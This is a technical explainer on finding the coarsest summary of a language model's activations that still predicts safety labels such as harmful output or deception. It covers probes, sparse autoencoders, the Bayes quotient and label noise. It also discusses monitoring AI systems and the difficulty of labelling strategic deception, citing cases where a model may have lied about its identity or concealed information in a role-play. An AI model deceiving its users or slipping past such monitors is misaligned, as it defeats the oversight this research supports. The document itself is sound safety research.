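# Finding the coarsest internal representation of an AI model that still predicts a safety-relevant property

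## What it means for a representation to be sufficient and as coarse as possible

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes thousands of numbers for each token as it produces its output. Researchers can often use these numbers to predict a safety property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the answer that follows will be deceptive. The prediction may require only a little of the information in the numbers. The problem is to find the coarsest summary of the model's internal state that still predicts the safety property as well as the whole state does. Statisticians have studied the general form of this problem since the 1920s under the name of sufficiency, and their definitions apply to language models almost unchanged.

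### Activations, labels and probes

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass along one vector per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds two updates to it, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The activation A at a given layer and token is the vector at that point, typically a few thousand numbers.

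The safety label Y is the property to predict, usually coded 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), the label records whether an input elicits a harmful response, and the activations are taken just before the model writes its first token. Labels can also cover longer stretches of behaviour. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies whole runs of agents that call software tools, which can be unsafe even when no single message is harmful.

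A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen activations to predict the label. *Learning to Stay Safe* uses the commonest kind, logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(W·h + b)

Here h is the activation, W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so we can read ŷ as a probability. The probe reduces the thousands of numbers in h to a single number.

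Two other tools produce richer summaries. A bottleneck is a narrow or noisy trained layer between the activation and the prediction, which forces the information used to predict the label through a small code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without safety labels, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary entries, called SAE features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, and a handful of them can serve as the summary. Barez and colleagues caution that many such features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

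### Finer, coarser, sufficient

Each of these summaries is a representation, meaning a function T of the activations. A representation sorts activations into cells, where each cell contains all the activations to which T gives the same value. One representation is coarser than another, and the other is finer, if it can be computed from the other. For example, whether a probe's score is above 0.5 is coarser than the score, which is coarser than the activation. The finest representation is the activation itself, and the coarsest is a constant, which puts every activation in one cell. Many pairs of representations can't be ranked this way. Two SAE features that switch on and off for different reasons can't be computed from each other, so neither is coarser. A representation with two cells therefore isn't always coarser than one with a hundred, and "coarsest" does not simply mean "fewest cells".

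A representation is exactly sufficient when, given T, the activations add nothing about the label:

P(Y | A) = P(Y | T)

The same condition has a form in terms of mutual information, written I. The quantity I(A;Y) is the amount by which knowing A lowers the best achievable log loss in predicting Y, where log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Since T comes from A, it cannot be more informative about Y than A is; information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Sufficiency is the case in which nothing goes missing:

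I(T;Y) = I(A;Y)

This definition applies when the goal is to predict the probability of the label. Under other losses, less information may be enough. Sufficiency also depends on the distribution of prompts, because P(Y | A) can change when the mix of prompts changes, and T may then stop being sufficient.

Sufficiency alone does not compress anything, because T = A satisfies the definition. So does any sufficient T with irrelevant extras attached, as the lecture notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) point out. A second condition has to rule out the waste. In the form that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) give in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a sufficient T is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient S:

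T = f(S) for every sufficient S

In terms of cells, T is then the coarsest sufficient representation. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) describes it as the coarsest partitioning of the input that loses no information. The paper also gives an equivalent description as an optimisation problem, in which T has the smallest I(A;T) of all sufficient representations and so retains the least information about the activations.

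The idea of sufficiency goes back to Fisher (1922), *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, which dealt with estimating an unknown constant from a sample. If one tosses a coin a hundred times to estimate its chance of heads, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the results has no bearing on the estimate. For minimal sufficiency, statisticians usually cite Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*.

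Fisher wanted to keep what a sample reveals about an unknown parameter of a family of distributions. With a safety label, there is instead one fixed joint distribution of activations and labels, and the goal is to keep what an activation reveals about the label of the same case. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) draws this distinction and works out the theory for the fixed-distribution problem. The formulas look the same, with Y in place of the parameter, but classical theorems about large samples do not transfer automatically.

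### Eight patterns and five cells

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a model has only eight possible activation patterns, a1 to a8, and the chance of an unsafe output takes five different values across them.

| Cell | Patterns | Total probability | Chance of an unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 | 1/5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | a3 | 1/5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | a4, a5 | 1/5 | 0.26 |
| 4 | a6 | 1/5 | 0.34 |
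| 5 | a7, a8 | 1/5 | 0.42 |

Where a cell has two patterns, let each have probability 1/10. Let T be the number of the cell.

Merging a1 with a2 loses no information about Y, because the probability of an unsafe output is 0.10 whether we know only that the pattern is in cell 1 or also know which of the two it is. The same is true of the other two pairs, so P(Y | A) = P(Y | T) everywhere and T is sufficient. The overall probability of an unsafe output is 0.26, and a forecaster who always gives 0.26 has a log loss of 0.573 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The best forecaster has a log loss of 0.538 nats whether they see the exact pattern or only the cell, so I(A;Y) and I(T;Y) both equal 0.035 nats.

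No partition coarser than T is sufficient, because it would have to merge at least two of T's five cells. For example, the cells with chances 0.34 and 0.42 are equally common, so the best forecast after merging them is 0.38, which is wrong for both. Learning which of the two cells a pattern came from would still change the forecast, so the merged partition is not sufficient. The merge raises the best log loss by only 0.0014 nats, but any increase means that predictive information was lost.

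The same reasoning shows that T is the coarsest sufficient representation in the strict sense. A sufficient representation S can never merge two patterns with different chances, so each cell of S lies inside one of the five cells of T, and the value of S determines the value of T. Of the 4,140 ways to partition eight patterns, exactly eight are sufficient, because each of the three pairs can be kept together or split and no other choice is possible. The five-cell partition is coarser than the other seven. Compared with the full list of patterns, it reduces the information kept about the activations from 2.03 nats to 1.61, and the 0.42 nats it discards don't help predict the label.

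The prediction is still poor. Even full knowledge of the activations improves the log loss by only 0.035 nats over a constant guess. A sufficient representation predicts the property exactly as well as the activations do, so if the activations are only weakly informative, the representation is too.

The five cells are the five values of P(unsafe | A). Sevetlidis proves the general version using the Bayes quotient, which groups together all inputs that have the same optimal prediction. When the optimal prediction is unique, a representation is sufficient exactly when it is at least as fine as this quotient, and the minimal sufficient representation is the quotient itself, up to relabelling. Under log loss, the optimal prediction is the probability of each label given the input, so for a yes-or-no label the quotient is a single number between 0 and 1. Replacing that number with its logarithm,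 or with an arbitrary name for each cell, preserves the information.

In principle, the coarsest sufficient representation for an unsafe-or-safe label is a single number, the output of a perfect probabilistic classifier. In practice, nobody has that classifier, and the function that computes that number from the activations may be very complicated. A probe's score is also a single number, but whether it is close to the perfect classifier's output is an empirical question.

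### Why anyone wants the coarsest summary

One reason to prefer a coarse representation is that it reduces storage and the need for labelled data. At two bytes per entry, a vector of 4,096 activations takes up eight kilobytes per token, whereas the index of one of five cells fits into three bits. Most of the saving in computation comes from reading activations at all, since the model has computed them anyway. A logistic probe on the full vector needs 4,096 multiplications, which is negligible beside running a second language model over the same text. *ForeSight* (2026) takes a step towards a coarser representation by distilling weak signals in the model's internal state at the first token into a sparse representation, which it uses to forecast whether the output will be risky.

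A person can also check a small summary. An auditor can read fifty prompts from each of five cells and judge what the prompts in each cell have in common. An auditor can't go through 4,096 coordinates one by one in a comparable way, and doing so would not help much, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues describe.

The main scientific reason to find a coarsest sufficient representation is that it would show which internal distinctions matter for the label. Activations in different cells have different risks, and any distinction dropped within a cell is irrelevant to the prediction. It is easy to guess wrongly which distinctions matter. *Agent Safety From Within* reports that the risk of an unsafe agent run can be read inside the model along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for harmful content, even though the same risk is lost in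 the outputs of guard models (classifiers meant to catch unsafe behaviour). A summary that kept only how harmful the text looks would put safe and unsafe runs of this kind into the same cells, even if it worked well on harmful prompts.

### Why real data never show exact sufficiency

The eight-pattern example was easy because the table listed the chances. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei remark that someone who knows the joint distribution has little left to learn, and that the challenge is to learn from a finite set of samples. In a real model, the activation is a vector of continuous numbers, and two different prompts almost never produce the same one. Each activation comes with a single label, 0 or 1, so we can't directly observe a chance such as 0.10.

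Even with only eight patterns, no finite sample can establish that two chances are exactly equal, so data cannot confirm exact sufficiency. If a1 and a2 each have a true 0.10 chance of an unsafe output, a thousand cases of each will give two counts near 100 that usually differ by ten or so. A rule that merged patterns only when their observed frequencies were equal would keep a1 and a2 apart and end up with eight cells. With a hundred cases each, the cells at 0.34 and 0.42 will often look alike, and one would merge them without noticing the loss of 0.0014 nats.

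Summaries built in practice also fall short of sufficiency by more than sampling noise. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that decides whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. For SmolLM2, a small model, they gave the controller the text of the governing policy and two SAE features, each recorded only as on or off. They derived losses between 0 and 1 from the scores of two human raters. The best possible rule using only these inputs had an average loss 0.0345 to 0.1166 higher than the best rule with full information, depending on the autoencoder and the set of cases. Li and Shen call this excess the information gap, and training the controller better cannot remove it.

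They picked out one pair of cases afterwards to illustrate the loss. A request that called for a referral and a request for fabricated documents fell under the same policy and had both features off, so the controller could not tell them apart. Assisting was best for the first and refusing for the second. Refusal, the best single choice for both, has an average loss of 0.3125, against 0.050 for a controller that can distinguish them.

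These figures don't carry over directly, because "full information" in Li and Shen's comparison means the situation, the policy and the recorded evidence, not the model's activations. Part of the gap may be information that the activations never contained, and the rest is information lost in reducing thousands of numbers to two features. Either way, the two features are not sufficient for the decision, and the same is presumably true, to some degree, of any short summary of a real model. We can instead require a representation to be ε-sufficient, meaning that its loss of predictive power stays within a stated tolerance ε, but then a single coarsest representation is no longer guaranteed.

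## Choosing the label, the loss and the permitted features

Even when sufficiency is exact, the coarsest representation is defined only for a given label, distribution of prompts and loss. The eight-pattern example had five cells because the goal was to forecast the probability of an unsafe output under log loss, for one mix of prompts. With a different goal, the same model and activations may need only two cells, or one.

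### From a risk score to an alarm

Suppose the prediction only has to trigger an alarm, and the loss is 7 units for a missed unsafe output and 3 for a false alarm. For a pattern with chance p of an unsafe output, the expected loss is 7p if the alarm stays silent and 3(1 − p) if it sounds, so sounding it is better when p is above 0.30. The alarm should sound for the cells at 0.34 and 0.42 and stay silent for those at 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, so the five cells can be merged into two. The average loss is 1.50 units per case whether the operator sees only the merged cell or the exact pattern.

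If the goal is only to make as few errors as possible, both kinds of mistake count equally and the threshold rises to 0.5. No pattern reaches that threshold, so the best policy is to call everything safe, and the coarsest sufficient representation is a constant. This can easily happen with rare harms, where a classifier can be very accurate without using the activations.

A risk score needs all five cells to output each pattern's own chance. Calibration is a weaker requirement, because it only requires the predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies. A two-cell score that outputs 0.18 and 0.38 is calibrated, since those are the true averages within its cells, but its log loss is 0.010 nats higher than the five-cell score's. That is almost a third of the 0.035 nats of information that the activations contain about the label.

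The coarsest representation also depends on the mix of prompts. If a deployment never produces the patterns a6, a7 and a8, every remaining pattern has a chance of an unsafe output below 0.30, so the alarm needs only one cell. The mix can also change a pattern's chance, which is an average over all the prompts that produce it. Suppose a2 comes equally often from ordinary chat, where its chance is 0.05, and from coding tasks, where it is 0.15. The average is 0.10, so a2 can share a cell with a1. On coding tasks alone, a2's chance is 0.15, and if a1 stays at 0.10, a risk score needs separate cells for them.

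### The Bayes quotient

Sevetlidis states the general rule using the Bayes action, which is the prediction or decision with the lowest expected loss for a given input:

d*(x) = the d that minimises E[ℓ(d, Y) | A = x]

Here ℓ(d, Y) is the loss from choosing d when the label turns out to be Y. A representation T is Bayes-sufficient if some rule c that reads only T picks a Bayes action for almost every input. The factorisation lemma puts this in terms of predictors: T is Bayes-sufficient exactly when at least one optimal predictor has the form c(T). If the Bayes action is unique for almost every input, there is only one optimal predictor to recover, and the condition becomes

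d*(A) = c(T) for some rule c

Two inputs with different best actions therefore can't share a cell, and the Bayes quotient, which groups inputs by d*, is the coarsest sufficient representation. This argument assumes that each input has a unique best action. If actions tie, a cell can contain inputs with different sets of best actions, as long as at least one action is best for all of them.

| Loss | Bayes action for a yes-or-no label | Cells in the five-value example |
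|---|---|---|
| Zero-one (counts errors) | The more likely class | 1 |
| Misses cost 7, false alarms 3 | Whether the chance is above 0.30 | 2 |
| Brier, (p − Y)² | The chance itself | 5 |
| Log loss | The chance itself | 5 |

*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) orders losses by how much they demand of a representation. One loss is at least as demanding as another if every representation sufficient for the first is also sufficient for the second. For a yes-or-no label, log loss is at the top of this order, because anyone who knows the label's probability can work out the best action under any other loss. A representation compressed for one decision may not be sufficient for log loss or for another decision. For example, an alarm with a threshold of 0.20 separates probabilities of 0.18 and 0.26, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.30 puts both in the same cell. Neither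 alarm's representation is coarser than the other's, and a system that runs both alarms needs three cells.

### What the experiments found

Sevetlidis first checks the theory on an artificial distribution small enough for exact calculation. Each case has a sign, plus or minus, and a level from 1 to 5, all equally likely. As the level increases, the chance that Y = 1 rises from 0.55 to 0.95 when the sign is plus and falls from 0.45 to 0.05 when it is minus. The sign alone therefore determines which class is more likely, but the chance of each class also depends on the level.

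| What the representation records | Cells | Best accuracy | Best log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 75% | 0.5623 |
| Sign and level | 10 | 75% | 0.5038 |
| Sign, level and an irrelevant number with seven values | 70 | 75% | 0.5038 |

All three representations have the same accuracy. Log loss is worse for the two-cell representation but in principle the same for ten cells and seventy, so a good score doesn't show that a representation is minimal. In practice, the extra cells increase log loss because each one needs its own estimate. With 10,000 training cases, the measured log loss was 0.5043 for ten cells and 0.5073 for seventy.

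Sevetlidis then trained small neural networks on noisy continuous inputs generated from the same distribution, with 30 seeds per condition. Some networks learned to predict the more likely class and others the probability, each through either a narrow or a wide layer. Probes on the frozen layers recovered the sign almost perfectly from every trained network. They recovered the level 20.0% of the time from the narrow classification layer, which is chance for five levels, and 31.3% of the time from the wide one. The wider layer let the classifier keep detail that its loss did not require. The probes identified the full combination of sign and level in 21.2% of cases from the narrow classification layer and in 57.6% from the wide probability layer. Even with the best probability network, they could not cleanly distinguish all ten combinations.

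A related experiment in the follow-up paper measures how much information such compression loses. A network trained to classify through a single noisy number reached 74.9% accuracy, the same as a network with the full input. When a new head learned to predict probabilities from the frozen code, its log loss was 0.516, against 0.499 for the full-input network. Retraining the whole network to predict probabilities lowered the log loss to 0.500, so the frozen code had dropped some of the relevant information in the input.

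The experiment on real data uses iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families. Sevetlidis trained image networks to recognise either the family or the species, then probed their frozen representations for the species. The probe was right 54.2% of the time on the wide species network, 42.9% on the wide family network and 31.5% on a family network with a 64-number bottleneck. The bottleneck removed species detail without hurting family recognition (82.3%, against 78.9% for the wide family network). The experiment is more an analogy to the theory than a test of it, because the networks learned different labels and nobody knows the true quotient for photographs.

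None of these experiments involves a language model, and the theorems cover only exact sufficiency under a known distribution. Sevetlidis leaves open two questions that anyone working with a real model faces: how excess loss relates to approximate recovery of the quotient, and how to distinguish a poor representation from too little data or poor training.

### Why the unrestricted answer explains nothing

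Without further restrictions, the coarsest representation of a single label is the ideal prediction itself, which is the probability for a risk score or the alarm signal for an alarm. This may be enough for monitoring, but a score of 0.42 doesn't show whether the risk comes from the topic, the wording or a hidden instruction. Any explanation would have to come from the function that computes the score, and the definition doesn't restrict that function.

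To learn something about the model, we have to restrict the representation. One way is to fix a vocabulary, such as a set of directions or SAE features, and allow only subsets of it. Suppose the eight patterns come from three on-or-off features: whether the request asks for instructions, whether it names a victim, and whether it asks how to avoid detection.

| Pattern | Instructions | Victim | Avoiding detection | Chance of an unsafe output |
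|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | off | off | off | 0.10 |
| a2 | off | off | on | 0.10 |
| a3 | off | on | off | 0.18 |
| a4 | off | on | on | 0.26 |
| a5 | on | off | off | 0.26 |
| a6 | on | off | on | 0.34 |
| a7 | on | on | off | 0.42 |
| a8 | on | on | on | 0.42 |

No feature can be dropped without loss. Without the one for avoiding detection, for example, a3 and a4 share a cell even though their chances are 0.18 and 0.26. The coarsest permitted representation therefore uses all three features and has eight cells, compared with five in the unrestricted answer, but a person can check what those features mean. The 0.30 alarm becomes a readable rule: sound it when the request asks for instructions and also either names a victim or asks how to avoid detection. The result depends on the vocabulary, because if the features had missed the victim, no subset would have been sufficient.

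Another way is to limit the reader, the rule that turns the representation into a prediction. Sufficiency as used so far allows any rule, even one that would take a huge network to compute. A logistic probe can only add up weights. In the three-feature example, it can still run the alarm without error by giving 2 points for instructions and 1 for each of the other features, and sounding the alarm at 3 points. But it can't reproduce the exact chances. Asking how to avoid detection adds nothing on its own, so its weight would have to be zero, yet it raises the chance from 0.18 to 0.26 when combined with a named victim.

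A limited reader also makes failure harder to interpret. As Sevetlidis points out, a successful probe shows that this kind of probe can extract the information, but a failed one may mean that the information is absent, the probe is too simple, or the data or training was inadequate.

Using several labels at once can also make the task more informative. *Inference Equivalence and Quotient Coding* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) works out the exact case for incomplete observations of physical scenes, where several possible scenes may fit the same measurement. A claim is valid if it holds in every scene that fits. The coarsest code that preserves all valid claims groups together the observations that support the same ones. Adding a claim can split these groups but never merge them. In one test, 145 sets of possible scenes reduced to 31 codes; in another, 1,913 sets reduced to 36 combinations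 of seven claims. Meng and colleagues also warn that a code with the fewest values need not have the fewest dimensions or require the least storage or computation.

For language models, a natural pair of labels is whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by harmfulness, while activations at the tokens that follow it cluster by refusal. A summary that kept only the probability of refusal would put a harmful request that the model is about to answer in the same cell as a harmless one. Keeping the probability of harmfulness as well separates the two. Adding labels doesn't rule out the trivial answer, because the coarsest representation is then just a longer list of predicted probabilities. Extra labels are most informative when the features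 come from a fixed vocabulary, because we can then see which features help predict several labels and which help predict only one.

### Harmful requests, harmful answers and intent

A representation that is sufficient for the wrong label can do very well in every test that uses that label. Labels that seem similar can differ widely. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and compared each prompt's label with a judgement of each answer. The two agreed on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were judged harmful.

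Part of this gap arises because two of the four prompt collections define "malicious" as an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not involve harmful content. The answer label also depends on the model, which no prompt label can capture. Of the 509 prompts that led to a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so for only one model and 18 for all seven. The coarsest representation for predicting harmful answers is therefore specific to one model, and a result for one of the Gemma models is weak evidence about Qwen.

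The choice also affects where to read the activations. Four of the five text classifiers that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned had a precision of 0.46 to 0.49 when they were given only the prompt, so more than half of what they flagged was safe. Adding the answer raised their precision to between 0.58 and 0.64. The prompt-only test was at some disadvantage, because all the classifiers had been trained on prompts and answers together. Activations taken just before the answer's first token may also give better predictions than the prompt text, since they come from the model that is about to answer.

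The boundaries of each label need the same care. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) starts with 390 requests from the refusal benchmark *SORRY-Bench*. It keeps 296 as clearly harmful and sets aside 29 dual-use requests, 33 that only breach a policy and 32 that are not harmful. The paper counts an answer as harmful if it gives usable help, even if it includes a warning. For reasoning models, *Chain of Risk* (2026) labels the reasoning and the final answer separately, because either can be unsafe.

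Deception is harder to label because it depends on the model's intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An observer can see a false statement and its effects, but not the attempt. An opossum that plays dead misleads by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and check whether the model's behaviour depends on what the listener believes.

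Existing test sets often don't establish whether a model was trying to deceive. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, like a short story. The benchmark's rule classes this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. In another case, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its false statement was not a lie. A representation compressed to predict such labels could record whether a prompt reads like fiction, which would make it useless for detecting real deception.

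Researchers can instead use a label that is easier to observe, though such labels have drawbacks. It is easier to get a model to state something it believes to be false than to get it to deceive strategically, but the labeller still has to establish what the model believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning are clear when the reasoning spells out a plan to deceive. But deception that the reasoning doesn't mention gets labelled honest, so these labels can't show whether a detector picks up deception or only deceptive text. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) labels an answer deceptive only if the evidence clearly supports an attempt to mislead. This rule protects against false accusations, but it also labels doubtful cases non-deceptive.

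### Noise in the labels

Even with a settled definition, labellers disagree. When annotators relabelled prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they matched the original label for 72.5% of them, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Automatic labellers also disagree. Pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels on 10–20% of samples in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's hate-speech labels differed from human labels on 13.6% of an existing set and 12.4% of a new one.

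Much of the disagreement over labels is about borderline cases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labeled whether 450 answers were refusals, and each pair agreed on about 90–95% of them. The paper's examples of disagreement are answers that comply only in part.

What noise does to the coarsest representation depends on whether the errors are related to the activations. Suppose the labeller calls a fraction α of safe outputs unsafe and a fraction β of unsafe outputs safe, regardless of the pattern. A true chance p then appears as

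p′ = α + (1 − α − β)p

As long as α + β is below 1, different chances stay different, so a risk score still needs the same five cells. But the labels carry less information. With 10% errors in each direction, the best forecaster's advantage over a constant guess falls from 0.035 to 0.020 nats, and small differences between cells become harder to detect.

An alarm is more sensitive to label errors, because its threshold stays fixed while the estimated chances shift. If a judge misses 15% of unsafe outputs and makes no other errors, the cell at 0.34 appears to be at 0.289, so an alarm set at 0.30 no longer sounds for it. A GPT-4o-mini judge in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) showed a similar one-sided pattern. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it called an unsafe answer safe. If we know the judge's error rates, we can adjust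 the threshold to match, here to 0.255. The design in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes this possible by using one sample with both trusted and judge labels and another with only judge labels.

Label errors related to the activations are more harmful, because they change the cells. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators relabelled as harmful 18.7% of the supposedly safe prompts that were adversarial (written to disguise their purpose) and 7.0% of those that were not. With errors like these, two activation patterns with the same true risk can appear to differ because one contains more disguised prompts. The coarsest representation that predicts the recorded label then separates the two patterns, and an auditor may mistake the labellers' habit for a distinction in the model. More data labelled the same way will not help, because the difference is in the labels.

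Two careful people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful without either making an error, so the split between annotators is also worth predicting. Sevetlidis tests this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each with a distribution of human answers. A forecast based on the true majority answer does 0.095 nats worse than one based on the full distribution, and 0.497 nats worse on the most ambiguous tenth of the images. For contested safety labels, the share of annotators who call an answer unsafe may therefore be a better target than the majority vote, although predicting it will usually require more cells.

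## Measuring how much predictive information a representation loses

For a fixed label, loss and mix of prompts, the shortfall of a representation is the extra average loss when the best possible rule predicts the label from the representation instead of the full activations. It makes sense to measure this before compressing further, because later steps can't recover information that earlier steps discarded.

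### Excess loss as a tolerance

Write R(T) for the lowest average loss that any rule can reach by reading only T, and R(A) for the lowest it can reach with the full activations. T is ε-sufficient if

R(T) − R(A) ≤ ε

Under log loss, R(T) is the conditional entropy H(Y|T), the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows T. Since T is a function of A, knowing both is the same as knowing A alone, so H(Y|A) = H(Y|A,T). The excess is therefore

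H(Y|T) − H(Y|A) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|A,T) = I(A;Y|T)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the activations add about the label once T is known. It is zero exactly when P(Y|A) = P(Y|T), so a tolerance of zero gives the original definition of sufficiency.

In the eight-pattern example, a tolerance of 0.002 nats, about 6% of the information the activations carry about the label, allows merging the cells at 0.34 and 0.42 but rules out the two-cell score. The excess also limits forecast error. For a yes-or-no label, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared difference between the forecast from T and the forecast from A is at most ε/2. An excess of 0.010 nats therefore allows a root-mean-square error of up to about seven percentage points in the chance of an unsafe output, which could matter a great deal for an alarm whose threshold is near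 the forecast.

### The best possible prediction is itself an estimate

Nobody knows H(Y|A) for a real model, so researchers usually estimate it with the held-out loss of a predictor trained on the full activations A. On average, this loss can't be lower than H(Y|A), so it tends to be an overestimate. Likewise, the held-out loss of a predictor trained on the representation T tends to overestimate H(Y|T). The difference between the two losses can therefore overestimate or underestimate the information that T loses. It tends to underestimate it, because the full activations are harder to learn from, which inflates the first loss more than the second.

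Under a standard large-sample rule, a reader with k free parameters trained on n cases has a log loss on new cases about k/(2n) nats above the best that this kind of reader could achieve. In Sevetlidis's artificial example, with 10,000 training cases, the rule gives an excess of 0.0005 nats for ten cells and 0.0035 for seventy, matching the experiment's measurements. A logistic probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 parameters, so with the same number of cases the rule gives about 0.2 nats. The rule is no longer accurate when k is so close to n, and penalising large weights removes much of the excess. Even so, a five-cell summary can easily beat the full activations on held-out data without containing any information that the activations lack.

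When the label is the model's own behaviour, we can also estimate a lower bound on H(Y|A). The model computes the activations from the prompt, so they can't predict the answer better than the prompt does. We sample many answers to each prompt to estimate its chance of an unsafe answer, then average the entropy of those chances over prompts to get the bound. If a trained probe's loss is close to this bound, a better probe could lower it only slightly. However, with m answers per prompt, the estimated entropy is too low by about 1/(2m) nats. With 20 answers, the error is 0.025 nats, which is most of the information in the eight-pattern example, so small tolerances require hundreds of answers per prompt.

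The same difficulty arises with accuracy. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) studies how to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. Existing estimators assume clean soft labels, the true probability of the label in each case, which only an oracle would know. Language models can supply substitutes, but good substitutes are still hard to obtain. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) instead computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable error on one finite dataset, for a class of predictors that includes the continuous ones. These bounds don't require independent samples, but they apply only to that dataset, not to future prompts.

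Sampling error also limits how small a tolerance we can test. The most precise comparison scores both predictors on the same held-out cases and averages the difference. For forecasts that are close together, the variance of this difference is about twice its mean, so an excess of ε is two standard errors from zero when

n ≈ 8/ε

Detecting the 0.0014 nats lost by merging two cells takes about 5,900 held-out cases, and detecting the 0.010 nats lost by the two-cell score takes about 750. The smallest excess detectable with 200 cases is about 0.04 nats, so a test of that size would often fail to distinguish the perfect five-cell summary from a constant guess. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of sufficiency. A better approach is to choose ε based on the intended use, then collect enough cases for the upper confidence limit of the excess to fall below it.

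### Four risks and three gaps

Li and Shen separate the possible causes of a poor prediction from T by comparing four average losses, or risks, on the same cases:

| Risk | Who decides |
|---|---|
| R_full | The best decision for each case, with full information |
| R_T | The best rule of any kind that reads T |
| R_D | The best rule in an allowed family D that reads T |
| R_fit | The rule that training produced |

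Each step down the table leaves fewer options, so the risk can only stay the same or rise. Adding and subtracting the middle terms gives

R_fit − R_full = (R_T − R_full) + (R_D − R_T) + (R_fit − R_D)

The first bracket is the information gap, the second is the accessibility gap and the third is the fitting gap. A richer family of rules can close the accessibility gap, and more data or better optimisation may close the fitting gap. Only a different input to the rule can close the information gap.

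Full information in this work means the situation, the policy and the evidence. To test sufficiency relative to the activations, we would replace R_full with R(A). The full gap then splits into the loss from the situation to the activations and the loss from the activations to T. We could divide the second loss further into losses from the autoencoder, from keeping only some features, and from recording those features as on or off. Li and Shen compare only full information with T, so their results can't show which step lost a distinction.

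If T takes finitely many values, we can calculate the information gap exactly from a table of losses. Let μ_i be the weight of case i and L_ij the loss of action j in that case. Then

R_full = Σ_i μ_i min_j L_ij

R_T = Σ_r min_j Σ_{i in cell r} μ_i L_ij

To get R_T, we add up each action's weighted loss within each cell, keep the smallest total in each cell, and sum these over cells. We can treat each cell separately because the action chosen in one doesn't affect the loss in the others. Choosing at random between actions doesn't reduce the loss, since an average of totals is never below the smallest of them.

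The two SmolLM2 requests from the first section, which share a cell, show the calculation:

| | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral request | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that can tell the requests apart assists with the first and refuses the second, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. If it can't tell them apart, the lowest average loss it can achieve is the smallest entry in the last row, 0.3125. The information gap for this pair is the difference, 0.2625.

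The result assumes that both requests are equally common. If 90% of such requests were legitimate, the best single choice for both would be to assist every time, with an average loss of 0.08, compared with 0.01 with full information. The gap falls to 0.07, but the controller now helps with every forged letter. An average can stay within its tolerance even when the loss on a rare kind of case is very large, so a separate tolerance for rare harms is worth setting.

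### The audit of on/off features

Li and Shen used this method on selected SAE features from small models in the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Phi families. The cases were synthetic, and they recorded responses for each one under all three strategies, so the loss table is complete. They tested the controller with and without the policy text. They selected the features on 144 fitting cases and then kept them fixed.

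For SmolLM2, two people independently scored 528 responses on safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factuality and overall quality, without seeing the automatic scores. Safety and policy adherence each made up 30% of the total, so the resulting loss measures rated quality, not the probability of harm. The strictest test used 96 cases from eight policy areas that were not used to select the features.

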